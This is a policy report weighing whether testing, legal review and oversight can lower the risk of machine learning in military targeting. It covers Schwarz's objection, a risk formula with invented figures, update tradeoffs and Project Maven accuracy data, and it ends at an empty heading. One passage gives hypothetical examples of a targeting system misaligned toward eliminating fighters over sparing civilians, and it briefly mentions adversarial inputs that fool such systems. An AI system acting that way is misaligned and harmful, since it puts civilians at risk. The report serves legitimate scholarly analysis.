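# Can governance reduce the risk of machine learning in military targeting, or only manage it? The Sisyphean objection and the case for a ban

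## The question and the terms it turns on

In machine learning, developers fit software to example data instead of writing rules for it. Armed forces use it in targeting, which includes finding, identifying, choosing, approving and striking a target, then assessing the result. Scholars disagree about whether testing, legal review, limits on use and human checks can make this use safer. The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts that they can. In *The (im)possibility of responsible military AI governance* (2024), she argues that the technology changes so often that regulators learn where the limits should lie only once a system is in use, when they can only manage the risk. The strongest form of this argument is the Sisyphean objection, that governing machine learning in targeting is endless work that never lastingly lowers the danger. Some critics conclude that states should ban machine learning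 in targeting. Schwarz herself asks for more attention to when and how armed forces should not use such systems.

In *Designing Lawful Military AI* (2025), the engineer Zena Assaad and the international lawyer Jessica Dorsey take the other side. They hold that militaries can keep these systems reliable and lawful if they build legal requirements and testing into every stage of a system's life. They read the reports from Gaza as evidence that militaries skip this work, and they want militaries to reject any system that cannot support lawful use. Both sides think current practice is bad, but they disagree about whether better practice would be enough.

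### From objective to strike

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the latest public edition of US targeting doctrine, divides targeting into six phases, which often overlap. In the first, the commander sets objectives, priorities and the actions forces may take. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describe the use of machine learning in this phase as more an aspiration than a reality.

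The second phase is target development. Analysts study how an adversary's air defence or fuel supply works and pick out the parts that matter. A proposal by an analyst or software to consider a person, object or place as a target is called a nomination. (US doctrine also uses the word for a later step, when commands submit finished targets for a given period.) Staff open an electronic folder on each possible target and record its location and function. Intelligence agencies may vet the target, which means checking that it is correctly described. A board then validates it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, and staff draw up a ranked list. Hospitals, schools, religious sites and other protected places go on a separate no-strike list.

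Software can enter this phase at several points:

- It can sort sensor data, filtering drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals down to what an analyst should look at.
- It can recognise objects, labelling a shape in an image as a missile launcher or a lorry.
- It can score people. A model compares someone's daily movements and contacts with those of suspected fighters, and a close match produces a nomination.
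- It can rank nominations, which decides what the staff look at first.

An early mistake can carry through to later stages of targeting. For example, a lorry mislabelled in the first sort may be listed in the validation board's folder with nothing to show that the label was a guess.

In the third phase, staff match weapons to targets and estimate the harm to civilians. In the fourth, the commander approves, rejects or amends the list and assigns forces. Blanchard and Bruun mention a US start-up that advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions, and a more protective idea, software that maps critical infrastructure to help staff better estimate civilian harm.

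In the fifth phase, units plan and carry out the strike through a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Some targets turn up too late for the plan, and the whole sequence may have to fit into the current day's operations. The same standards apply to these targets, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff concede that staff might describe them in less detail before the strike. Machine learning can help to follow a moving vehicle in this phase. It can also guide the weapon at the end of its flight, with recognition software on board a drone keeping it aimed at the target after jamming has cut the operator's radio link. The sixth phase is damage assessment, which also sometimes uses software, and its results inform the next round of targeting.

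### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions to the people who decide. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human action. Militaries can use decision-support systems at almost any stage of the targeting cycle, but can use autonomous weapons only when carrying out a mission.

For Blanchard and Bruun, the practical difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems is how an error leads to harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only when a person believes the output and acts on it. Safeguards for autonomous weapons therefore focus on ways to intervene and on advance limits on target types, area and duration. For decision support,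 preventing harm depends almost entirely on whether users can and do challenge wrong recommendations.

Operators of decision-support systems do not always judge the recommendations for themselves. Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it, and time pressure makes them less likely to question it. An operator who approves every recommendation is using a decision-support system almost as an autonomous weapon. Some systems can also belong to either class depending on a setting. The US Patriot air-defence missile system, for example, has a manual mode, in which the operator decides to engage, and an automatic mode, in which the system does so itself.

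Experts also haven't agreed on what "autonomous weapons" means. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats this as a critical gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes a separate, behaviour-based definition for weapons whose use of modern AI creates new risks, because existing frameworks group them with conventional autonomous weapons.

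The line may also be moving. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report, quotes the new text as describing future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", in place of systems in which a human initiates them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The two statements are compatible, since the official was describing current systems and the doctrine passage is about future ones.

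### Learned software and written rules

Autonomy does not require machine learning. Under some classifications, a landmine is an autonomous weapon, and it follows a simple rule: it explodes under enough pressure. Older decision-support systems also ran on rules that experts wrote. An engineer can read such a rule and work out where it will go wrong.

A learned model has no such rule to read. Developers show it many labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's labels mostly match theirs. Because nobody has written down how to identify a launcher, the developers find out how well the model works by testing it on further examples. The result holds for scenes like those in the test. But a model trained on images of desert might be used in snow. Such a difference between the training data and the data in use is called distribution shift, and it can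 make a good test score useless.

The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) calls machine-learning systems "inherently unreliable" on roughly this ground, which is too strong, because reliability always depends on the environment, and written rules and human analysts fail as well. Blanchard and Bruun argue more carefully that every technology has reliability problems, but AI can fail in ways that its users cannot predict or can barely notice. Assaad and Dorsey, who believe in testing, grant that a dataset covering every aspect of a battlefield is almost impossible to assemble. How much such a gap matters depends on how far the conditions of use differ from those of the test, which varies between systems.

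### Three legal duties

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies whatever software an armed force uses. The principle of distinction allows attackers to target only combatants, military objectives and civilians who take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires those who plan and carry out attacks to take constant care to spare civilians, which includes verifying the target and doing what is feasible to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm.

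States agree that people remain responsible for these judgements but have not agreed how far a commander may rely on a machine's output when making them.

### Reducing a risk and managing it

In this report, risk reduction means lowering expected wrongful harm below what it would be without the machine-learning system. Risk management means identifying, limiting, accepting and monitoring a risk, whether or not it falls. A force that logs and investigates every error and retrains its model monthly is managing its risk, perhaps very well, but may still harm more civilians than it did before it had the model. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the safeguards are in place.

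US doctrine contains a clear example of managing risk without promising to reduce it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that intelligence agencies vet targets to clarify the risk and uncertainty attached to them, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike". Vetting may well prevent bad strikes in practice, but only if commanders, who remain free to strike, act on what they learn from it.

The baseline for reduction is the same force in the same war without the machine-learning system. It is not zero. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes targeting as "inherently estimative", and analysts misidentified buildings and people long before any model helped them. The baseline also includes the number of strikes that the force would have carried out without the software, and much of the disagreement comes down to that number. A simple formula makes this visible:

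**Expected wrongful strikes = N × e × m**

N is the number of nominations, e is the share of nominations that are wrong, and m is the share of wrong nominations that pass review. "Review" covers every check between nomination and impact, from the vetting analyst's to the pilot's final check. A strike counts as wrongful if it hits something that was not a lawful target, whether or not anyone broke the law in ordering it. The formula assumes that every nomination that passes review leads to a strike, and it counts a strike that kills one person the same as a strike that kills fifty. It also leaves out civilians killed beside a correctly identified target, whose deaths fall under the proportionality rule.

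The figures in this table are invented.

| Case | N | e | m | Risk per nomination | Expected wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 50 | 10% | 20% | 2% | 1 |
| Assisted | 1,000 | 4% | 40% | 1.6% | 16 |
| Manual, at the assisted scale | 1,000 | 10% | 20% | 2% | 20 |

In the assisted case, the software makes fewer mistakes than the analysts did (4% against 10%), but the reviewers catch a smaller share of them, plausibly because they have less time for each nomination. A team with 100 hours for review can spend two hours on each of 50 nominations, but only six minutes on each of 1,000. Automation bias and limited vetting capacity also tend to reduce the share of mistakes caught. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because it would strain the intelligence agencies and take attention away from high-risk cases.

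The first two rows allow a defender of the system to report truthfully that the risk per nomination has fallen from 2% to 1.6%, and a critic to report just as truthfully that wrongful strikes have risen sixteenfold. The defender can also use the third row to argue that if the force was going to work through 1,000 nominations anyway, it would have made 20 wrongful strikes by hand, so the software has prevented four wrongful strikes.

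The right manual row to use as a baseline depends on what the force would have done without the software, which nobody can observe directly. The available evidence suggests that software raises N. Task & Purpose, a military news site, quotes General Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, as saying that his command often left information unused because it did not have enough analysts. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System did with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Work tends to grow when it needs so many fewer people. Still, the 2003 figure shows that a rich military can reach a large N by hand if it assigns enough people.

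Real campaigns have reached the scale of the lower rows. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that US forces hit 1,000 targets in Iran within the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign and more than 2,000 within about a week. ABC17 News quotes Votel's later successor, General Kurilla, on a system built to strike over a thousand targets every 24 hours. These are counts of strikes, and they don't give e or m. The nominations behind a day's strikes may be much older, because commands keep target databases for years.

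The formula also shows what governance would have to achieve. With N at 1,000 and e at 4%, reviewers would have to cut the share of wrong nominations they let through from 40% to 2.5% to bring the expected total back to one. Alternatively, the force could leave that share at 40% and cap nominations at about 62, but it would then lose most of the speed it bought the software for.

Whether that speed is worth having depends on how much the military needs the extra strikes. If reviewers approve every correct nomination, the manual force hits 45 lawful targets and the assisted force hits 960. If the additional 915 include missiles that would otherwise have hit a city, holding back leads to deaths that the formula does not count. If most of them are minor, the 15 additional wrongful strikes come with little military gain. The US Air Force warns that targeting cut off from the commander's objectives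 becomes "target servicing", in which staff match available weapons to available targets. The proportionality rule does not settle the matter, because commanders apply it to each attack separately and not to the total.

Military interests partly align with protecting civilians. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, from the European policy think tank cep, calls for binding and verifiable procedures for human control. In it, the ethicist Niël Henk Conradie argues that avoiding targeting errors also saves resources and preserves international credibility. These benefits give commanders a good reason to want e and m low, but no reason to want fewer nominations.

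## The argument that governance can never catch up

Schwarz published her argument in December 2024 on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict. At the time, governments were holding summits and signing declarations on responsible military AI, while armed forces were using more decision-support systems in combat. In her view, the promised protection of civilians had not followed. She gives three reasons why governance stays behind, concerning the technology, its funding and the behaviour of its users.

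### Updates, investors and wider use

Military software changes quickly. Schwarz cites an estimate that drones need updates every six to 12 weeks to remain effective, and she expects AI systems to need them more often because they are more complex and conditions in war keep changing. Each substantial update may break something that worked before, so someone has to check the system again, and armies at war rarely have time to do that. New types of model also fail in new ways. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, brought "hallucinations" (false outputs with no basis in the data) while regulators were still working on older problems such as bias.

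The drone estimate covers whole aircraft systems, including radios and navigation as well as any target recognition. Schwarz gives no figure for decision-support systems, and a model that picks out bridges in satellite images could plausibly go much longer than 12 weeks without an update.

Her second reason is venture capital. By her count, investors had put about $130 billion into military technology start-ups since 2021. Nearly 90% of start-ups fail, so investors need very large returns from the few that succeed, and sooner than traditional arms manufacturers do. This gives them a motive to push armed forces towards faster contracts, riskier bets and products that ship early and get fixed later. They lobby for this and hire former officers and officials to help. Schwarz grants that these start-ups still hold a fairly small share of the defence market.

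Assaad and Dorsey, who have more faith in testing than she does, describe the same change. They think Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast and breaking things has spread to military purchasing, where speed and scale now come before legal compliance. They also note that Meta and Google have quietly dropped long-standing promises to keep their AI out of weapons and surveillance.

The third reason is that a force with such a system tends to find more uses for it. These systems work better with more data and more links to other systems. Schwarz remarks that self-driving cars would, in theory, work perfectly if every pedestrian carried a sensor. Once staff rely on a system, they look for other places to use it and no longer ask whether they should. In targeting, she worries most about a move from recognising targets, where the system finds what an analyst is already looking for, to "discovering"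 them, where it marks people as suspicious whom no analyst was looking for. She cites as a precedent the "disposition matrix", which the United States used to produce targets in the early 2010s. She calls a greater emphasis on discovery "highly plausible", but this is a forecast and needs evidence from actual systems.

Schwarz still welcomes the summits, but she thinks they will fail unless armed forces are willing to do without AI when its risks exceed its benefits, when investors' interests conflict with the wider aims of the international community, and when its use works against limiting violence. Otherwise, she expects governance will only manage the risk.

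The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) goes further on similar grounds. It calls governance "insufficient" against the profits and power that developers seek, and wants to ban all military use of AI. Schwarz's three reasons lead to that conclusion only if no safeguard a military could realistically adopt would be enough.

### Faults that stay

Three months before Schwarz, Viveros Álvarez (2024), a lawyer on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, made a different argument on the same blog. In *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, she calls AI systems "immutably fallible". The blog's introduction to her article describes their risks and inefficacies as "a permanent fact".

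She traces the fallibility to three defects. Brittle systems fail under distribution shift. If enemy fighters unlawfully use one ambulance, for example, a system might start to treat all ambulances as targets. Systems also hallucinate patterns, so a man might be targeted because he went to the same school as a fighter. And they can be misaligned, which here means putting a goal such as eliminating fighters above constraints such as sparing civilians. These examples are hypothetical, and the article gives no measured error rates.

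Viveros Álvarez also doubts that outsiders could trust such rates. Some systems keep learning from new data while in use, so an advertised success rate may no longer hold. (A force can avoid this by freezing the model between versions, but then it has to test each new version.) Armed forces also often keep the details of their systems secret. Even if someone could confirm a low error rate, she argues, there are so many targets that thousands of civilian lives would still be at risk.

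Still, she asks for more governance. She wants states to subject decision-support systems to the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons, though she doubts the review will be enough. She also wants effective human judgement before and throughout every operation. These demands make little sense unless safeguards do some good. She later sat on the drafting committee of *Responsible by Design* (2025), guidance on military AI from the global commission GC REAIM. In *Piercing the Veil* (2026), Viveros Álvarez objects to dividing AI governance into silos.

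### Three claims under one label

In Greek myth, Sisyphus must push a boulder up a hill for ever, and it rolls back down each time he nears the top. Neither Schwarz nor Viveros Álvarez uses the image, but "Sisyphean" is a convenient label for the worry that their arguments raise. The label covers three separate claims:

- Residual risk: no safeguard ever brings the risk to zero.
- Erosion: every reduction in risk is later undone by updates, new places and adapting opponents.
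- Net harm: whatever the safeguards, total wrongful harm stays higher than it would be without machine learning.

Only erosion really matches the myth. The three claims also need different evidence, and they support a ban to very different degrees.

The residual-risk claim is true of every weapon. Shells fall short and pilots misread maps. The duty of precaution allows for this because it requires only what is feasible. If a risk above zero were enough to justify a ban, states would have to ban artillery too. The case for a ban should depend on how large the remaining risk is and how well anyone can estimate it.

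In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues adapt a method from climate policy to answer those questions. They combine the likelihood of harm with its severity to get the magnitude of a risk. The magnitude depends on the hazard (a larger warhead, say), who is within reach, how vulnerable those people are and what protections exist, such as remote shutdown or limits on where the weapon can operate. They also assess the quality of the evidence behind the estimate. They then compare the magnitude with the amount of risk a community will accept in pursuit of its aims. The resulting thresholds sort weapons into those states should prohibit, those they should allow under conditions and those that are broadly acceptable.

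This method leaves room for a ban on some systems. The ICRC, for example, wants to rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons. Blanchard and colleagues reply that predictability comes in degrees, so regulators need a way to decide how much is enough. They add that even a highly unpredictable weapon might be acceptable under certain conditions if its actual impact were negligible.

The weak point is who sets the acceptable level of risk. Blanchard and colleagues want a forum of many interested groups to set it, but admit that the relevant global community is hard to define. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that technologists have meanwhile set the levels themselves, because legislatures and civil society have not agreed on any. Civilians who live where the weapons will strike probably have the least say in the decision, although they have the most at stake.

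### A tragic view of prediction

Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, offers a more philosophical version of the residual-risk claim. He argues that people who decide on war need a "tragic sensibility", meaning that they should accept that uncertainty is permanent, foresight has limits and unrestrained ambition is dangerous.

Renic writes about the decision to use force at all. Just war theory, the tradition of moral thought about when and how to fight, holds that a state should not go to war without a reasonable prospect of success. Humans have a poor record of judging that prospect, which makes a predictive model appealing. Many Russian and Western experts, for example, expected Ukraine to fall quickly in 2022. But a model would have to learn from past successes, and "success" means different things in different wars. For Ukraine it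 could mean recovering Crimea or surviving as an independent state. Renic also thinks a model would have correctly predicted NATO's quick victory in Libya in 2011 but missed the political collapse that followed. He thinks such a system probably cannot be tested against every scenario, and he recommends leaving time in the process for people to deliberate.

Renic's argument applies only partly to targeting. A building either is or is not an ammunition store, and troops may be able to check afterwards. The argument applies better to proportionality, where no dataset contains agreed right answers. That is a good reason to leave proportionality judgements to a person, but a weaker reason to forbid software that finds ammunition stores.

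Filler also sees war as tragic, but he opposes a prohibition. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, he argues that every option open to a commander leaves the commander with some guilt, including refusing AI that could reasonably have reduced civilian harm. His argument is persuasive only if the AI really would have reduced the harm, and he describes the AI option as "less proven" than the human process it would replace.

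### The update problem

Erosion is a stronger objection than residual risk because a force can test a system properly and still lose the benefit of testing. Suppose developers release a new version every eight weeks and a full test takes six. These figures are invented, although eight weeks is within the range Schwarz cites for drones. The force can wait for the test results before using a new version, or it can field the version immediately and test it while it is in use.

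If the force waits for each version to pass the test, the version is six weeks old when it enters service and 14 weeks old when its tested successor replaces it. If the force fields each version at once, the version in use is never more than eight weeks old, but for six of those eight weeks nobody knows whether it passes. The untested period would be half of each version's time in service if a new version came every 12 weeks, and all of it if one came every six weeks.

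The better choice depends partly on how fast a model gets worse with age. Suppose that 4% of a sound new version's nominations are wrong, and that this share rises steadily as conditions change. The 4% is the invented figure for the assisted case in the earlier table.

| | Wait for the test | Field at once |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the version in use | 6 to 14 weeks | 0 to 8 weeks |
| Time in use without test results | None | 6 of every 8 weeks |
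| Average error, rising 0.5 points a week | 9% | 6% |
| Average error, rising 1 point a week | 14% | 8% |

The analysts in the earlier table, working by hand, were wrong in 10% of their nominations. If errors rise by half a percentage point a week, both policies do better than that. At one point a week, only the force that doesn't wait for its tests does better. The careful force does worse than the analysts once errors rise by more than 0.6 points a week.

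The table assumes that every update is sound, but some may be faulty. In this example, a faulty version is wrong in 40% of its nominations. A force that waits never fields the faulty version, but it keeps the old one for another eight weeks. A force that fields updates at once uses the faulty version for six weeks, until testing reveals the fault, and then returns to the last sound version. If the error rate rises by half a percentage point a week, fielding at once is better only when fewer than about one update in eight is faulty.

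Supporters of testing can reply that a force could test what has changed and rerun a fixed set of old cases, instead of running a full test every time. If that took one week, a force that waited for the results would use versions between one and nine weeks old. Its average error would be 6.5% at the slower rate of decline and 9% at the faster one, both below the analysts' 10%.

Partial retesting works well for the ordinary software around a model, such as a map display, because engineers can usually tell which parts a change affects. It is less reliable for the model itself, because retraining can change a large share of its parameters. A version that performs better in snow may perform worse in desert, and engineers can't discover this by reading the code. Rerunning old test cases reveals the problem only if they include enough desert scenes. A sensible force would therefore use partial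 tests for small updates and still run a full test from time to time.

Reports of errors in use would supply new test cases. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (2026) recommends wider testing partnerships for AI in weapons, drawing on the record of self-driving cars. The US road-safety regulator requires companies that run them on public roads to report crashes. Armed forces would find this harder to copy, because a company knows when its car has crashed, but a force may never find out that the people it killed were civilians.

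### New places and adapting opponents

Distribution shift can also make a model worse without any update, when a military force moves it to conditions unlike those it was trained on. In Filler's example, an algorithm trained in cities flags as hostile behaviour that may be ordinary in the countryside. He blames the person who relied on the system's certificate without considering where it applied. A force can limit this problem by recording the conditions its tests covered and refusing to use the model elsewhere, though it then gives up some of the flexibility it wanted.

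Opponents are harder to deal with because they look for weaknesses the tests missed. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) predicted that finding and exploiting AI's weaknesses would become "a permanent feature of military strategy". Viveros Álvarez warns of inputs designed to make a system classify civilian infrastructure as a military objective.

Decoys and camouflage have always fooled human analysts, so this counts against machine learning only if models are easier to fool or slower to correct. Models may well be slower to correct, since a trick that works against one copy should work against every identical copy until developers replace it. A human analyst who spots the trick can warn colleagues the same day, while in the example above, a force that waits for its tests could need up to 14 weeks to field a correction, even if developers included it in the next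 version.

Erosion therefore supports a ban where errors climb back above the level they would be at without machine learning before a tested replacement is ready. Where upkeep usually prevents this, a narrower rule would do. Approval for a model could expire after a set period, or when the force moves it, and the force would have to stop using the model until it passed testing again. Schwarz herself asks for procedures that allow a force to decline to use a system that has not been properly tested.

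### Whether institutions would stop

Commanders would have to obey an expiry rule in the middle of a war, when the system was helping them and a rival might not be waiting for its own tests. Schwarz's point about investors is a reason to doubt that commanders would comply.

Filler thinks critics blame the technology for a human failure, and that any gap in accountability comes from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". He compares the commander to a ship's captain who is asleep when a negligent collision happens. The navy still relieves her, because she was responsible for making sure the crew could act properly without her. He also thinks AI could make it easier to hold people responsible, since a system can record the information it used and the options it rejected. But he argues that commanders must not use a system they cannot reliably understand in the setting where they want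 to use it, and that a simpler system may be the better choice.

cep likewise says that the primary failure in AI-enabled targeting "is not technological". It blames incentives, automation bias and political resistance to accountability, although its list of causes also includes the opacity of the systems.

This reply weakens the claim that the danger is built into machine learning, but it does less to show that governance will succeed. If investors and wartime pressure lead institutions to make the same bad choice each time, civilians face the same danger as if the fault lay in the software. The reply does suggest where to look for a remedy, such as purchasing contracts that pay for retesting or promotion rules that don't punish an officer for switching a system off. Holding a commander responsible after a wrongful strike doesn't prevent that strike, and it lowers the expected harm only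 if it makes other commanders more careful.

### Whether total harm rises

The net-harm claim would justify a ban most directly, but nobody can settle it by reasoning alone. Schwarz points out that violence was surging as these systems spread. That undermines the promise of a quick and clean war, but it doesn't show how many people would have died without them.

Viveros Álvarez's point about volume and Schwarz's point about discovery both bear on the comparison because they concern N, the number of nominations in the earlier formula. Schwarz's point probably also concerns e, the share of nominations that are wrong. Most people in any population are civilians, so a search through all of them can produce many wrong names even if the software misjudges only a small percentage.

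Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* adds that better accuracy would not remove the danger, because regimes and terrorists could use a weapon that distinguishes friend from foe to target particular people or groups for assassination or genocide. A lower error rate would not prevent this harm, which comes from accurate strikes on people whom nobody should be attacking.

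By contrast, the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, finds it plausible that AI will reduce both mistaken identifications and unintended harm to civilians. It describes systems that scan for passing civilians or for the symbols on humanitarian sites, and that can pause an attack when they detect a risk. Such a system could reduce harm without adding any target nominations. Whether it does so in practice depends on how often it detects civilians and how often the force overrides it.

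The net-harm claim is difficult to defend because it is supposed to hold "whatever the safeguards". A single well-documented system that lowered total harm would refute it, and a campaign in which harm rose would not be enough to prove it, because stricter safeguards might have changed the result. Critics could more easily defend the narrower claim that a particular kind of system raises total harm under the safeguards that forces actually apply in war, which would still support a ban on that kind of system.

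### One word for many systems

In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that the whole debate needs this narrowing. Military "AI" includes software that translates intercepted radio calls, recommends people to kill, steers a missile or predicts when an engine will need repair. A criticism of one does not always apply to another, so they want writers and regulators to name the system they mean. In a footnote, they list a 2020 article by Schwarz among works that use the term imprecisely.

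Wood and colleagues illustrate this with two uses of machine learning in targeting. Software that nominates targets lets people hand over part of the decision about who may live or die, and it can encourage automation bias. With "last mile" autonomy, a person has already chosen the target or set narrow limits, and software completes the attack. They think the concerns about this second use are generally reliability, predictability and mistaken targeting.

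Schwarz's three reasons apply unevenly to these systems. Her update figure comes from drones, where jamming and camouflage change quickly, but a drone that only follows a target its operator has picked does not discover new targets. Her worry about target discovery fits software that scores people, but she has no update figure for that software. Hallucination in language models is little evidence about the reliability of a model that only labels images, though such a model makes other errors. Investor pressure could affect any of these systems, although it will be weaker where a traditional manufacturer builds the system over many years.

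Examining a specific system can also raise doubts about it. Wood and colleagues look at the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose targeting algorithm was trained on more than 800,000 image frames. They calculate that this is a little over nine hours of footage at the speed of cinema film, and less than four at 60 frames a second. They reasonably ask whether this is enough for a weapon that will probably kill the people inside the vehicles it hits. But running time is a rough measure, because 800,000 frames from many landscapes, seasons and types of vehicle could teach a model far more than the same number from a single test range.

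## Project Maven: image recognition away from its training data

The phrases "immutably fallible" and "inherently unreliable" describe machine learning in general. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, is a good test of them. Its image-recognition software has operated over desert, jungle, snow and open sea, and the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson has uncovered accuracy figures for several of these settings. If the software did badly everywhere, critics would have a case against the method, but if it did badly only where its developers had few training images, better data might fix the problem.

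### From drone video to a targeting platform

In 2017 the United States was recording far more drone video than its analysts could watch. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, approved Project Maven that April to have software search the footage for objects. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on the project, reports that Work had seen a demonstration of a model that a start-up had trained for $120,000 to put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. By the end of the year the project had its first detectors in the field.

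Google, an early contractor, chose not to renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. The data company Palantir then built the map display that became the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes the programme, which includes the image-recognition models, from the platform, which shows the models' detections alongside other intelligence. In 2024, US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources.

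The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing Maven for targeting in 2020. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an exercise that summer in which the software picked a decommissioned tank out of satellite images, soldiers confirmed it, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. Two years later the corps was using Maven to pass possible Russian targets to Ukraine, 267 of them on its busiest day. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. Every US combatant command now uses it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), and US forces relied on it in the war with Iran. In October the Marine Corps made it available to all its commands, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026).

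A platform can spread like this even while its detectors remain poor, because users also value having all their intelligence on one map. The accuracy figures below are for the detectors only.

### How a detector labels an image

A detector starts from an image as a grid of numbers that record the colour or brightness of each pixel. It runs them through a long series of calculations whose settings come from training. The output is a set of boxes around parts of the image that might contain an object. Each box comes with a raw score for every class on a list that the developers chose, such as launcher, lorry and bus. A formula then turns the raw scores into confidence scores between 0 and 1. A common one is:

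**confidence in class k = exp(s_k) ÷ [sum of exp(s_j) over all classes j]**

Here s_k is the raw score for class k, and exp is the exponential function, which makes every number positive and stretches the differences between them. If the raw scores are 4 for launcher, 1 for lorry and 0 for bus, the confidence in "launcher" is 94%. The software shows the box if the highest confidence passes a threshold the engineers set. On the Maven Smart System, the analyst then sees a yellow box and decides whether the label is right.

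A detector can miss a real object or raise a false alarm, and changing its threshold reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. With a lower threshold, it finds more launchers but also mislabels more lorries as launchers.

Early Maven models treated each frame of video as a separate image. They might find a truck in one frame and miss it in the next, so the labels flickered. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that in Somalia the flicker distracted the drone analysts so much that they soon stopped using the software. Engineers can deal with flicker by linking detections across frames, so it isn't evidence of a deeper limit.

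### The published figures

The numbers journalists quote most often come from Manson's Bloomberg article of late February 2024. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of that article, reports that in tests Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps were correct 84% of the time. Military Times, citing the same article, adds that Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, and credits the data to the Pentagon. It printed these figures in the present tense in 2026, when the tests were at least two years old.

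Neither account gives the number of images or the time the analysts had for each. Manson later told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms, partly because it had no baseline for human accuracy. So the 84% is probably best read as one group of analysts' score on one set of images.

Other figures come from early press coverage, such as Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, and from Manson's 2026 book, which *Point, click, destroy* (2026) reviews.

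| Setting | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| First combat trials, December 2017 | About 80% accuracy on people, vehicles and buildings | Trajectory Magazine, from Defense One |
| Somalia, first deployment | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Afghanistan, by 2021 | 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines, before 2022 | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, early 2022, before retraining | 10% to 30% | The Wire China |
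| Tests published February 2024 | About 60% overall, under 30% in adverse conditions | Military Times, from Bloomberg |

None of these rows describes the software in late 2026. CSIS writes that the platform's performance has "improved dramatically" since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but gives no accuracy rate. The most recent evidence concerns ships. In 2023, Maven's developers began collecting images of Chinese vessels on a large scale, and officials later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy at sea was still "not where anyone would want it to be".

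The figures in the first two rows may measure different things, which would explain why they look contradictory. A detector that finds 80 of 100 real vehicles and also draws 120 boxes around rocks has found 80% of the vehicles, but 60% of its detections are wrong. Early praise adds to the apparent contradiction. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported in December 2017 that military users thought highly of the technology, while Kraus writes that special operators in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it.

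Civilians are mainly at risk from false alarms. In the Philippines, Manson says, the algorithms "couldn't recognize anything", which made them useless to the force but not especially dangerous to anyone else. In Afghanistan in 2018, they labelled trees as people and rocks as buildings. These errors were more dangerous because a false label can start the process of nominating a target.

According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it arrived in Ukraine. If analysts searched 1,000 square kilometres containing 100 military vehicles, and the detector found 60 of them, it would also draw 10,000 incorrect boxes at that rate. Only about six boxes in every 1,000 would be right, and checking them all at ten seconds each would take 28 hours. Analysts can reduce this work by ignoring areas where no troops could be, and few of the boxes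 would become nominations. But a detector that finds 60% of the targets can still leave nearly all the sorting to people. In Manson's book, one officer used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe his own part in that sorting.

In one case, the same software also outperformed a human analyst. The analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When the Maven team ran the same video through its model, the model detected the man in less than a second. The team that built the software ran this comparison, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that such models are unreliable everywhere.

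### What a test in one place guarantees in another

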